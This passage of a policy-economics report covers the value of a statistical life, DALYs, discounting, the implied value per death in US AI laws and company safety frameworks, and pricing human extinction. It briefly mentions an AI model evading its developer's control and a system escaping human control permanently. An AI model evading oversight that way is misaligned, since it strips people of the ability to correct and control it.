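The other remedy is to give more weight to a poor person's dollar. If a 1% change in income matters equally to everyone, a dollar is worth ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income. If the VSL elasticity is 1, the poor country's VSL of $1.42 million, times a weight of 10, is $14.2 million again. The weights also apply to economic damage, so a theft from poor households counts for more, which a single VSL doesn't achieve. But the analyst has to choose how steeply the weights rise as income falls, and not everyone accepts that a cost-benefit analysis should use them. Viscusi (2025), in *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments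 and Guidance for Future Revisions*, objects to a weighting scheme that the US government briefly adopted in its guidance for regulators.

US agencies use the same VSL for rich and poor Americans. The EPA applies its default regardless of the age, income or other characteristics of the people affected. Yet HHS gives future Americans a higher VSL because it expects them to be richer. The two practices are hard to justify by one principle, and seem to be a compromise between what the willingness-to-pay method implies and what the public will accept.

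### Life-years lost and DALYs

A count of deaths treats the death of a 20-year-old and the death of an 80-year-old alike, and so does a single VSL. The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) does not. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost, whether to early death or to illness:

$$\text{DALYs} = \text{years of life lost} + \text{years lived with disability}$$

Years of life lost equal the number of deaths times the years each victim could still have expected to live. Years lived with disability equal the number of people affected, times how long the condition lasts, times a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death).

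Suppose two epidemics each kill 1,000 people. Everyone killed by the first is 80 and had about 9 years left, while everyone killed by the second is 20 and had about 60. Each epidemic also leaves 500 survivors with lung damage that lasts ten years and has a disability weight of 0.2.

| | Deaths | Years of life lost | Years lived with disability | DALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims aged 80 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
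| Victims aged 20 | 1,000 | 60,000 | 1,000 | 61,000 |

The second epidemic causes six times as many DALYs as the first but kills no more people. Bioweapon models that estimate only deaths miss this difference, which could matter because diseases vary a lot in the ages of the people they kill. Such models would also omit the survivors' 1,000 DALYs.

DALYs avoid the income problem because the Global Burden of Disease study, the main source of DALY estimates, uses the same standard life expectancy for every country. A death at 20 therefore counts as the same number of lost years in Chad as in Switzerland. The original version of the study, from the 1990s, discounted future years at 3% and gave a year of young adult life more weight than a year of infancy or old age, on the grounds that others depend on young adults. Critics objected that the age weights valued people by their usefulness, and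 the study dropped both adjustments in 2010. DALYs also don't measure stolen money, so including a developer's cyber risk would still require a conversion rate.

### From VSL to the value of a life-year

To convert DALYs or life-years into money, an analyst needs a monetary value per year. Agencies usually get one by spreading the VSL over the years a typical person has left. Kearsley uses a person aged 40, the average age in the VSL studies, who can expect to live another 40.7 years. Simply dividing the $14.1 million VSL by 40.7 gives about $346,000 a year.

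HHS does not use plain division, because it discounts. Discounting means counting a future benefit for less than a present one, by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 3%, a year of life that lies 30 years ahead counts as 1/1.03³⁰, or 0.41 of a year now. At 7%, it counts as 0.13. Adding up all the remaining years this way, the 40-year-old has 23.1 discounted years left at 3%, and only 13.7 at 7%. The same $14.1 million divided by fewer years gives a larger amount for each:

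$$\frac{\$14.1 \text{ million}}{23.1} \approx \$611{,}000 \qquad \frac{\$14.1 \text{ million}}{13.7} \approx \$1{,}030{,}000$$

A higher discount rate thus raises the value of a life-year, which is the opposite of what one might expect. It also narrows the gap between young and old victims, since most of what a 20-year-old loses lies far in the future. For the deaths in the two epidemics, treating the 9 and 60 years as certain:

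| Method | Value per life-year | 1,000 deaths at 80 | 1,000 deaths at 20 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSL for every death | none | $14.1 billion | $14.1 billion | 1.0 |
| Life-years, no discounting | $346,000 | $3.1 billion | $20.8 billion | 6.7 |
| Life-years, 3% | $611,000 | $4.8 billion | $16.9 billion | 3.6 |
| Life-years, 7% | $1,030,000 | $6.7 billion | $14.5 billion | 2.2 |

All four rows use the HHS central VSL, yet the dollar value of the deaths at age 80 still differs more than fourfold between the highest and lowest rows. A figure of $611,000 per life-year is consistent only with years discounted at 3%, so it should never be multiplied by undiscounted DALYs. Multiplying it by the 60,000 undiscounted years of life lost at age 20 would give about $37 billion, more than twice the correct figure.

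HHS also publishes a value for the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is similar to the DALY but measures healthy life gained instead of lost. At a 3% discount rate, a QALY is worth $726,000. This is more than a plain life-year because most people are not in perfect health, so the value of the 40-year-old's life is divided by fewer discounted QALYs (19.5) than discounted years (23.1).

### The dispute over age

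Spreading the VSL evenly over remaining years assumes that people value their safety in proportion to the time they have left. The evidence for this is mixed, and older people are often willing to pay quite a lot for safety. In *A Tale of the Tails*, Kniesner and Viscusi (2024) accept life-year values for small changes in life expectancy but criticise arbitrary adjustments to the VSL itself for the very young and the very old.

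US agencies have tried adjusting the VSL for older people and for children, and both attempts ended badly. In a 2003 analysis of a clean air proposal, the EPA used a lower value for people over 65. The public called it the "senior discount", and agencies have avoided anything similar since. In April 2024, guidance from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household products, set the VSL for children at $26 million, twice the adult value, as an alternative calculation alongside the main one.

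The commission withdrew that guidance on February 24, 2026, and gave its reasons in the Federal Register (2026). The doubling rested on four surveys of parents, two of them outside the US, that covered illnesses such as cancer rather than accidents with products. The value assigned to a person's life would also have halved on their 18th birthday. The commission added that doubling the benefits of child safety rules looked like a way to get the rules it wanted.

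These are good objections to that particular number, but they are less persuasive against the idea that a child's death is a greater loss, which the surveys do point towards and which follows from counting years. The commission says it can give children priority openly, as a policy choice, without building that priority into the estimate. Modellers could do the same with catastrophe estimates by reporting deaths by age, which would let readers apply either view, instead of only a total in DALYs or dollars, which already reflects the modeller's choice between them.

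### Circular A-4 and deaths in the future

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, gives US agencies general instructions for this kind of analysis in Circular A-4. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* explains that, under the 2003 version, agencies should not adjust the VSL for age but should consider showing life-year values too. That version sets discount rates of 3% and 7%.

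OMB replaced the 2003 Circular A-4 in 2023. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell reports that the new version dropped the 7% discount rate and began at 2.0%, falling gradually to 1.1% for effects in the second half of the next century. The new version also allowed for distributional weights. It applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 2025. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB rescinded the new version in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text, which HHS also cites in its 2026 values. Viscusi thinks any Republican administration would probably have done the same, since the revision made it easier for regulations to pass.

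The discount rate matters most for distant harms. If the VSL stays at $14.1 million, a death 30 years from now is worth $7.8 million today at 2%, $5.8 million at 3% and $1.9 million at 7%. A death in 100 years is worth about $16,000 at 7%. Income growth offsets part of the discounting. If the VSL rises by 1.1% a year, as HHS assumes, the death in 30 years is worth $8.1 million at 3%.

Many people find it absurd that a death should matter less because it happens later. The usual defence is that agencies discount the money, not the life. A dollar invested now will buy more safety in 30 years, and an agency that ignored this would have a reason to postpone every life-saving measure indefinitely. The defence works reasonably well over a few decades, when the people who invest the money and the people who benefit are largely the same. It gets weaker over centuries, because nobody can promise that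 the money will reach those who would die. For the yearly estimates that most risk models produce, discounting barely matters unless the modeller also converts deaths into life-years.

### The EPA stops monetizing

In January 2026 the EPA issued a final rule on emissions from stationary combustion turbines, which burn fuel to generate power, without putting a dollar value on the rule's health benefits. Reilly (2026), in *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*, describes this as a major break from precedent. In its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), the agency announced that it would no longer monetize the benefits of reducing ozone and PM2.5 (fine particles, which cause most of the deaths from air pollution) until it had enough confidence in the modelling.

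The policy goes beyond turbines. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) cites a December 2025 internal email in which a supervisor told staff that political appointees planned to add language about "uncertain" benefits to all new clean air rules.

The EPA mainly argues that its past figures gave the public a false sense of precision. It also questions whether to count benefits in places where the air already meets the national standard, and benefits from pollutants that a rule did not target. A spokeswoman said that declining to monetize health effects is different from declining to consider them. That distinction has some merit. Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation* points out that the EPA must by law set its national air quality limits on health grounds alone, without regard to cost.

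Hubbell and Krupnick, economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, reply that the EPA has published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and that outside scientific panels have repeatedly approved its methods. The national standards are a policy choice, they say, and the evidence shows no level below which fine particles are harmless. They add that the costs are uncertain too, yet the EPA still publishes them as numbers and discusses their uncertainty in only six lines. *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026), in The Regulatory Review, argues that the EPA used to exaggerate these benefits, but it also opposes leaving them out of the comparison with costs.

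Uncertainty about a benefit is a reason to publish a wide range. Leaving out the number counts the benefit as zero, which the evidence rules out. For example, the EPA estimated that its stricter 2024 limit on fine particles would avoid up to 4,500 deaths and bring up to $46 billion of net benefits in 2032, with as much as $77 of benefits for each dollar spent. Those figures imply costs of about $0.6 billion. Without the health benefits, the analysis would show only those costs.

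Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November 2026, makes a similar comparison for the EPA's recent and proposed rollbacks of vehicle and power plant standards. Its models project 95,000 additional deaths from air pollution between 2032 and 2050. For the power plant rollback alone, the lost health benefits are worth more than double the savings the EPA expects.

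In the turbine rule, the EPA said it would go on quantifying emissions, but it did not switch to counting deaths. Its doubts were mostly about how many deaths the pollution causes, and estimates in either deaths or money depend on that number. The rule is therefore weak support for stating harm in deaths, although it is sometimes cited for that purpose because a count of deaths needs no VSL that an agency could withdraw.

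## The value per death implied by AI laws and company policies

US agencies that put a value on a statistical life publish the figure. The people who write rules for AI generally don't publish one, but many of their rules define a catastrophe by a number of deaths or a sum of money. Dividing the money by the deaths gives an implied value per death. For California's main law on frontier AI, this is $1 billion / 50 = $20 million. That probably isn't the value the legislature put on a life, but the ratio does affect which harms meet the law's threshold first.

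### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, became law when Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on September 29, 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". In the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, this means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to either of these outcomes:

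- "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people"
- "more than one billion dollars" in "damage to, or loss of, property"

The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in share value doesn't count.

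An earlier version of the bill had a threshold of more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in "damage to rights in money or property", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

New York's RAISE Act changed in the same way. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the original version applied to 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages. The amendment, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), uses California's thresholds of "more than fifty people" killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from one incident. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

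Newsom had vetoed an earlier and much stricter California bill, SB 1047. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined "critical harm" as "mass casualties" or at least $500 million of damage, if the harm came from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model committing crimes with limited human oversight. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the bill listed only mass casualties. It never set a number for "mass casualties", so it doesn't imply a single value per casualty. The implied value is $50 million if 10 casualties are enough, and $5 million if it takes 100.

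### Companies and the EU Code of Practice

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for the most serious risks, defines "severe harm" in a footnote as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or "hundreds of billions of dollars" in economic damage. OpenAI (2026) still called this policy the foundation of its approach in May, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on how its practices fit Californian and European rules. The newer document includes risks of "severe harm" in its definition of systemic risk.

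Both of OpenAI's figures are imprecise. Taking "thousands" as 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" as $200 billion gives $100 million per death, but other readings range from $22 million ($200 billion / 9,000) to $450 million ($900 billion / 2,000).

Anthropic defines its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in words rather than numbers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* quotes them from version 3.2 of the company's policy, which was current in April 2026. The lower threshold concerns weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and the higher one concerns damages "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". The comparison with COVID-19 suggests well over 10 million deaths, but the threshold includes no sum of money. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is 3.4, effective July 8.

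METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes how other developers define their thresholds. Google DeepMind's biological threshold comes closest to the language of expected harm. It applies when a model's help results in "expected harm at severe scale", but the definition gives no figure for "severe". Meta starts from scenarios that could "produce a catastrophic outcome". xAI promises "quantitative thresholds" in its policy, and METR notes that the company heavily emphasizes benchmarks, which don't measure harm in any unit. None of the passages METR quotes to explain these three companies' thresholds contains a death toll or a sum of money.

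Measure 4.1 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign the code to define "measurable" tiers of systemic risk in terms of what models can do. Companies may add risk estimates to these tiers. The measure doesn't set a minimum number of deaths or euros, so two companies could both comply while using very different definitions of a catastrophe.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) acknowledges that developers have no standard numerical definition of catastrophe. The paper counts economic damage as catastrophic at "tens of billions of dollars", about a tenth of the threshold in OpenAI's own policy. It also cites the UK's National Risk Register, which defines a catastrophic event as one that causes more than 1,000 deaths or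 tens of billions of pounds of economic damage.

### The implied values compared

The table includes two definitions from expert surveys discussed earlier, because they allow the same calculation. The laws and OpenAI count serious or grave injuries along with deaths, but the calculation does not account for this.

| Definition | Deaths | Money | Implied value per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
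| Earlier SB 53 and original RAISE Act | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Current SB 53 and RAISE Act | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| UK National Risk Register | 1,000 | tens of billions of pounds | £20–90 million |
| OpenAI | thousands | hundreds of billions of dollars | about $100 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute survey question | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

The current state laws imply a value per death of 1.4 times the $14.2 million that the US Department of Transportation (DOT) uses, which is within the Department of Health and Human Services' range. Their earlier versions implied about 0.7 times DOT's figure, and OpenAI's policy implies about seven times. On their own, these figures might look like genuine attempts to value lives, though OpenAI's is somewhat high.

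The surveys make that reading hard to defend. One implies a value per death of about $100,000, which is about 140 times lower than DOT's, and the other implies about $2 billion, which is about 140 times higher. It's very unlikely that either group of researchers believed its figure. Each group seems to have picked a number of deaths and a sum of money that would each count as a catastrophe by itself, and legislators may well have done the same.

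### "Or" does not set an exchange rate

A drafter who really valued a death at $20 million, and wanted a line at $1 billion of total harm, would add the two kinds of harm together:

$$\text{property damage} + \$20 \text{ million} \times \text{deaths} > \$1 \text{ billion}$$

Under this rule, which values each death at $20 million, an attack with 30 deaths and $500 million of property damage would count, because the total is $1.1 billion. It doesn't count under SB 53. The law compares each kind of harm with its own limit and never adds them, so nobody had to put a dollar value on a death to write it.

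SB 53 has a second pair of triggers, with a very different ratio. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. One kind is a loss of control that causes "death or bodily injury", and one injured person is enough. If nobody is hurt, property damage from a loss of control makes the incident reportable as a catastrophe only above $1 billion. Dividing the property threshold by the injury threshold gives $1 billion per injury. The RAISE Act has the same provision.

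California's reporting rules probably reflect a wish to hear about injuries early without getting a report on every financial loss, rather than a judgment that an injury is worth $1 billion. The definition of catastrophic risk similarly determines what developers have to write about. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis of the bill, *SB 53*, calls the approach "very light-touch" and notes that it prescribes no particular standards. SB 53 contains no decision about how much to spend on preventing deaths, which is what a VSL is for.

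The evidence that drafters saw the triggers as equivalent is slightly better for SB 1047. The bill extended "critical harm" to other grave harms of "comparable severity" to those it listed, which makes most sense if the listed harms were roughly comparable to each other. Unfortunately, this is the bill that gives no number for casualties, so we can't calculate a value per death from it.

Using the two triggers to compare risks can still imply an exchange rate between deaths and money. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes comparing biological risk directly with the 50-death trigger, partly to avoid what it calls a "contestable conversion parameter", and cyber risk with the $1 billion trigger. These comparisons need no conversion. But anyone who then treats a biological risk at its trigger as equal to a cyber risk at its trigger is using a rate of $20 million per death, even if they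 didn't intend to.

### Injuries and property

Even if the drafters meant the triggers to be equal, $20 million per death would be a poor estimate of the value they had in mind. The committee's summary describes the bill as covering "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", but the enacted definition states both triggers differently.

A serious injury counts the same as a death toward the threshold of 50, so an incident with 5 deaths and 46 serious injuries exceeds it. If a serious injury is a tenth as bad as a death, that incident is equivalent to 9.6 deaths, and the implied value is $1 billion / 9.6, or $104 million per death. For an incident with 51 serious injuries and no deaths, the implied value is $196 million per death.

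The money threshold counts only damage to or loss of property, which is narrower than economic damage. If an attack shuts a factory without breaking or taking anything, the owner still loses output and the workers may lose wages. Lawyers could argue over whether some of these losses count, since the law includes intangible property. If property made up a fifth of the economic damage in a typical attack, the attack would need to cause $5 billion of economic damage to reach the $1 billion threshold, and the implied value would be $100 million per death.

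Both corrections raise the figure, so $20 million is at the low end of what the drafters could have meant. OpenAI's ratio needs only the correction for injuries, because its policy already refers to economic damage.

### Where the numbers came from

The implied value per death in SB 53 doubled from $10 million to $20 million when the threshold fell from 100 people to 50. The committee's analysis lists the main amendments that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, including fewer incident reports, lower fines, and the exclusion of losses in share value. The change to 50 people isn't on the list because it widens the bill. Neither the list nor the committee's summary gives a reason for choosing 50 people or $1 billion.

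New York's numbers seem to have come from California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that Hochul had threatened to replace the bill's entire text with California's law or veto it. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then agreed to use California's wording for much of the bill while keeping several of New York's own provisions. The value per death implied by New York law therefore doubled in a negotiation over whose text to use, possibly without anyone discussing the value of a life.

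Inflation will also change the implied value per death, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't raise their dollar amounts each year with consumer prices, as SB 1047 would have. At 3% inflation, $1 billion in ten years will be worth about $740 million in today's money, so the implied value will have dropped from $20 million to about $15 million if neither law is amended. DOT's VSL will meanwhile have risen with prices and incomes. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers every year, but not the definition of "catastrophic risk."

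### What the ratio does affect

The ratio of a rule's dollar threshold to its death threshold determines whether the rule reaches deadly or financial harms first, whatever the drafters intended. At DOT's VSL, $1 billion is worth about 70 deaths. SB 53 applies from 51 deaths, so it is a little stricter about deaths than about property damage. The gap is much larger in OpenAI's definition, where $200 billion is worth about 14,000 deaths at DOT's rate but the other trigger is met at around 2,000. A purely financial disaster therefore has to be about seven times as bad as a purely deadly one before OpenAI's policy classes it as severe.

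One can defend that as a deliberate priority, since insurance and government aid can make up for lost money but can't bring anyone back. But it means a developer whose main danger is financial crime faces a higher threshold than one whose main danger is a pathogen.

### Harms that meet neither trigger

Some very large harms are below both of the limits in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The attack with 30 deaths and $500 million of property damage is one. Others are:

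- harm spread over many incidents, such as a wave of small frauds that costs $50 billion a year (in the cyber model of *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, most of the yearly damage comes from events far too small to be catastrophes by themselves)
- a stock market crash, because of the exclusion for share values
- an illness that puts a million people in bed for a week, if a court doesn't consider it a serious injury
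- discrimination, mass surveillance or a manipulated election
- an AI system that escapes human control and keeps its freedom for good, without killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or costing anyone more than $1 billion of property in one incident

The last of these is slightly surprising, because evading control is one of the three kinds of conduct the laws list. But the conduct counts as a catastrophic risk only if it also risks causing enough casualties or property damage.

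Other harms are large enough but fall outside the definition because of how they happen. If criminals direct a cyberattack themselves and use a model only for advice, the model hasn't acted without meaningful human oversight, so the attack might kill hundreds of people without qualifying. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave "precise instructions" for an attack on critical infrastructure. Both current laws also exclude risks from lawful federal government activity, which could include military uses.

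The legal definitions of a catastrophic risk do not distinguish between harms above their limits, so 51 serious injuries and the death of everyone on Earth both qualify in the same way. Developers may still use "multiple-tiered thresholds" in the frameworks they publish.

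## Putting a price on human extinction

An estimate of expected harm requires a figure for the harm from every outcome, while a legal threshold does not. If the estimate is in money and extinction is one of the outcomes, someone has to put a price on extinction.

The obvious way to price human extinction is to multiply the number of deaths by a dollar value per death, as an agency would for a road safety rule. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so at a round $10 million each, the total is $82 quadrillion ($82,000 trillion), or roughly 700 times annual world economic output.

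Some of the excess comes from using an American value for everybody. US output is about $85,000 per person, so a VSL of $10 million is about 118 years of output per person. If the VSL is proportional to income everywhere, extinction costs about 118 years of world output, or $14 quadrillion, which is still more than anyone could pay. Pindyck and Martin (2017) point out in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* that the VSL times a country's population can easily exceed the present value of the country's next 40 years of GDP.

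### Posner's $600 trillion

Richard Posner, a US judge and legal scholar, arrived at a much lower price in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. According to *The Big One*, a review of the book (Parson, 2007), Posner assumed that an asteroid 10 kilometres wide would kill 6 billion people, doubled that number to account for future people who would never live, and valued each life at $50,000, for a total of $600 trillion.

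The $50,000 is about a hundredth of a normal VSL. Posner used this lower value whenever the yearly chance of death was below 1 in a million. A two-kilometre asteroid strike is more likely, at about 1 in 250,000 a year, so he valued each of its 1.5 billion victims at $2 million, for a total of $3 quadrillion. His figure for the deaths of a quarter of humanity was therefore five times his figure for extinction. In a talk that Reason reported, Posner also priced a plague that kills 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, which is also more than his figure for extinction.

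Parson finds none of Posner's reasons for the cut persuasive. Posner noted that studies of risky choices don't cover such small risks, but at $5 million per life, avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $5, which seems hard to measure in people's behaviour. Posner also said that people ignore tiny risks. They do ignore some, but they tend to overestimate those that are unfamiliar or that they dread. In consistent models of choice, the value of a life is roughly constant for all risks below about 1 in 1,000. It changes when risks are large, as with near-certain extinction.

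### What happens to the VSL as risk grows

Let $u(w)$ be the satisfaction, or utility, that a person gets from wealth $w$ while alive. Let $v(w)$ be the utility of the same wealth if the person dies, which isn't necessarily zero, because people care what they leave to their families. If the risk of death is $p$, expected utility is $(1-p)u(w) + p\,v(w)$. The VSL is the rate at which the person could trade wealth for safety while keeping that sum constant:

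$$\text{VSL} = \frac{u(w)-v(w)}{(1-p)\,u'(w)+p\,v'(w)}$$

The numerator is what the person loses by dying. The denominator is the average value of an extra dollar, where $u'$ is its value to the living and $v'$ its value to the dead. As $p$ rises, the denominator gives more weight to $v'$, which is smaller than $u'$, so the VSL rises. This happens because people who will probably die have little reason to hold on to their money. Pratt and Zeckhauser's *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth* introduced the name "dead-anyway" effect for this.

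If a dollar is worthless to the dead, the formula reduces to the ordinary VSL divided by $(1-p)$. A VSL of $10 million becomes $20 million at a 50% risk of death and $1 billion at 99%. *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002) objects that the usual explanation assumes there are no markets for life insurance and annuities. That objection is fair for ordinary deaths but not for extinction, because no insurers or families would survive to settle a claim.

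Wealth has the opposite effect. The formula gives the price of a small increase in safety for someone who still has all their money. Buying a lot of safety makes a person poorer, so each further dollar becomes harder to give up. Wealth limits the total a person can pay, but not the compensation they might demand for accepting a risk.

To see how quickly the figures diverge, take Pindyck and Martin's typical values for an American: lifetime consumption of $1.5 million and a VSL of seven times that, or $10.5 million. Suppose that each halving of consumption hurts twice as much as the one before (utility of $-1/c$), and that money is no use to the dead. A VSL this high then implies that death is as bad as losing seven-eighths of one's lifetime consumption. Setting expected utilities equal gives:

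$$\text{most they would pay} = \$1.5\text{m}\times\frac{7p}{1+7p} \qquad \text{least they would accept} = \$1.5\text{m}\times\frac{7p}{1-8p}$$

| Risk of death | VSL × risk | Most they would pay to remove it | Least they would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $105 | $105 | $105 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,500 | $10,400 | $10,600 |
| 1% | $105,000 | $98,000 | $114,000 |
| 5% | $525,000 | $389,000 | $875,000 |
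| 10% | $1.05 million | $618,000 | $5.25 million |
| 100% | $10.5 million | $1.3 million | no sum is enough |

For risks up to 1 in 1,000, the three columns agree to within about 1%, as Parson's rule of thumb suggests. At 5%, which some surveys of AI experts give as the median chance of extinction from AI, the compensation is more than twice the payment. From 12.5% upwards, no compensation is enough, because even unlimited wealth if we survive can't make up for the chance of extinction. Cardoso and Dahis make the general point in *Calculating the economic value of non-marginal mortality risk reductions* that multiplying deaths by the VSL treats the VSL as constant, which is accurate only for small changes in risk.

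If the same proportions held for everyone, the $82 quadrillion figure would fall to about $10 quadrillion as a measure of willingness to pay, and no finite sum would be enough as compensation. Compensation is arguably the right measure for a risk that someone else creates, but it gives no finite figure for near-certain extinction.

### Nobody left to pay or be paid

A person can borrow against future earnings to pay for an operation, but humanity has nobody to borrow from and can spend at most what it produces. Compensation has a similar problem. It normally moves resources from the people who create a danger to those who suffer from it, but if everyone dies, the payers are victims too and the recipients can't spend the money.

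Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, explains how extinction differs from other disasters in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture from May. Economists often represent society's welfare as a sum over time:

$$W = E\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,u(c_t)\,S_t\,dt$$

Here $c_t$ is consumption at time $t$, $\rho$ is the discount rate, and $S_t$ is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A war or a recession lowers $c_t$ for some years before it recovers. Extinction sets $S_t$ to zero permanently, so every later term disappears. Economic damage from ordinary disasters is a poor guide to the loss from extinction because there is no recovery afterwards.

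Most of those later terms belong to people who don't exist yet. Leigh points out that these people can't vote, bargain or buy insurance, and that no market shows what survival is worth to them. A price based on willingness to pay can therefore include them only through what living people would give up on their behalf, or through a number the analyst chooses. Posner took the second approach and doubled the deaths. Tseng, Chen and Hwang, in *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), instead try to value humanity's survival over roughly a million years. They find that the benefit of halving non-natural risks depends on the discount rate and economic growth, and their main case uses no discounting.

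### Pricing a small change in the probability

A government deciding whether to fund a safety measure can ignore most of these difficulties. A good measure might lower the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9%, not from 100% to zero. Since extinction kills everyone, that cuts each person's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, which is about the largest change for which the VSL is reliable. The people who pay are alive when they pay, can afford it, and get a lower risk of death in return. If the measure is worth its cost to them, the government can justify it without deciding how to value future people. Leigh says that a way of valuing small risk reductions is "often enough for policy analysis".

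Posner used the $600 trillion figure to check whether the US was spending roughly the right amount on detecting asteroids, which was about $4 million a year. That amount makes sense if the yearly chance of a $600 trillion loss is about 1 in 150 million, which is close to real estimates for a 10-kilometre asteroid. For the asteroid that would cause a $3 quadrillion loss, it makes sense only if the yearly chance is 1 in 750 million, but the real figure is about 1 in 250,000. Posner concluded that the US should spend more, and Parson agrees.

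Even when the risk is tiny, though, the price put on extinction can determine whether a project is worthwhile. Posner also considered a particle collider that some feared might destroy the Earth. Its net benefit was $400 million before counting that risk. With a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million over ten years of operation, the risk added an expected cost of $500 million, more than the benefit. At 1 in 500 million, an upper bound from the European laboratory CERN, the expected cost was only $10 million, and the collider was worthwhile. But Parson notes that using a conventional value of life would multiply these costs by 40 to 100. The $10 million would become $0.4–1 billion, and the collider would at best break even.

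Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* makes the fullest case for standard cost-benefit analysis. They consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, and start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next 100 years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. An American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years is then about 1%, around ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

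They propose a package of measures, such as prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research, at a cost of less than $400 billion over ten years. The calculation goes like this:

1. The package lowers the chance of a catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe kills at least 5 in 9 people, so each American's risk falls by about 0.055 points.
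3. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
4. At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range at the time, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
5. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the discount rate is 7%, it is worth $646 billion today.

The package passes the cost-benefit test even though Shulman and Thornley chose each of these inputs to make passing difficult. With their preferred figures (a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are worth about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost. These benefits exclude any value for future generations. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive.

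Step 4 has the same form as the naive product, but it makes sense here because people regularly make decisions about sums of this size. Before discounting, the cut in risk is worth about $3,900 to each American and costs each of them about $1,200, spread over a decade. The weak part is the estimate that the package cuts risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it mainly with a thought experiment, asking whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000 worlds like ours. The estimate is also of little use for AI in particular, because they allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, about 3% of the costs they list, and don't say how much of the cut in risk comes from that money.

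### Jones's formula

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers only the risk from AI. At $10 million per life, a person would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year of US GDP per person. The payment can plausibly exceed a year's income because it protects the rest of the person's life, perhaps 40 years or more. Spread over 20 years, it is about 6% of income a year.

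That would be the right amount to spend only if the money removed the whole risk. Jones therefore adds a term for effectiveness:

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \text{effectiveness}\times\text{risk}\times\text{value of life}$$

Here $s$ is the share of GDP to spend each year. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is a multiple of one year's consumption. With cautious inputs of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life ($10 million divided by $56,000), the right-hand side is 0.018, so the best share is about 1.8% of GDP.

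Effectiveness and risk both change as spending grows, so Jones also solves a full model. In its baseline, the risk is 1% and arrives once, after ten years. Money can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. Putting these numbers into the model gives a single equation:

$$e^{6.93s} = 4.23\,(1-s)^2$$

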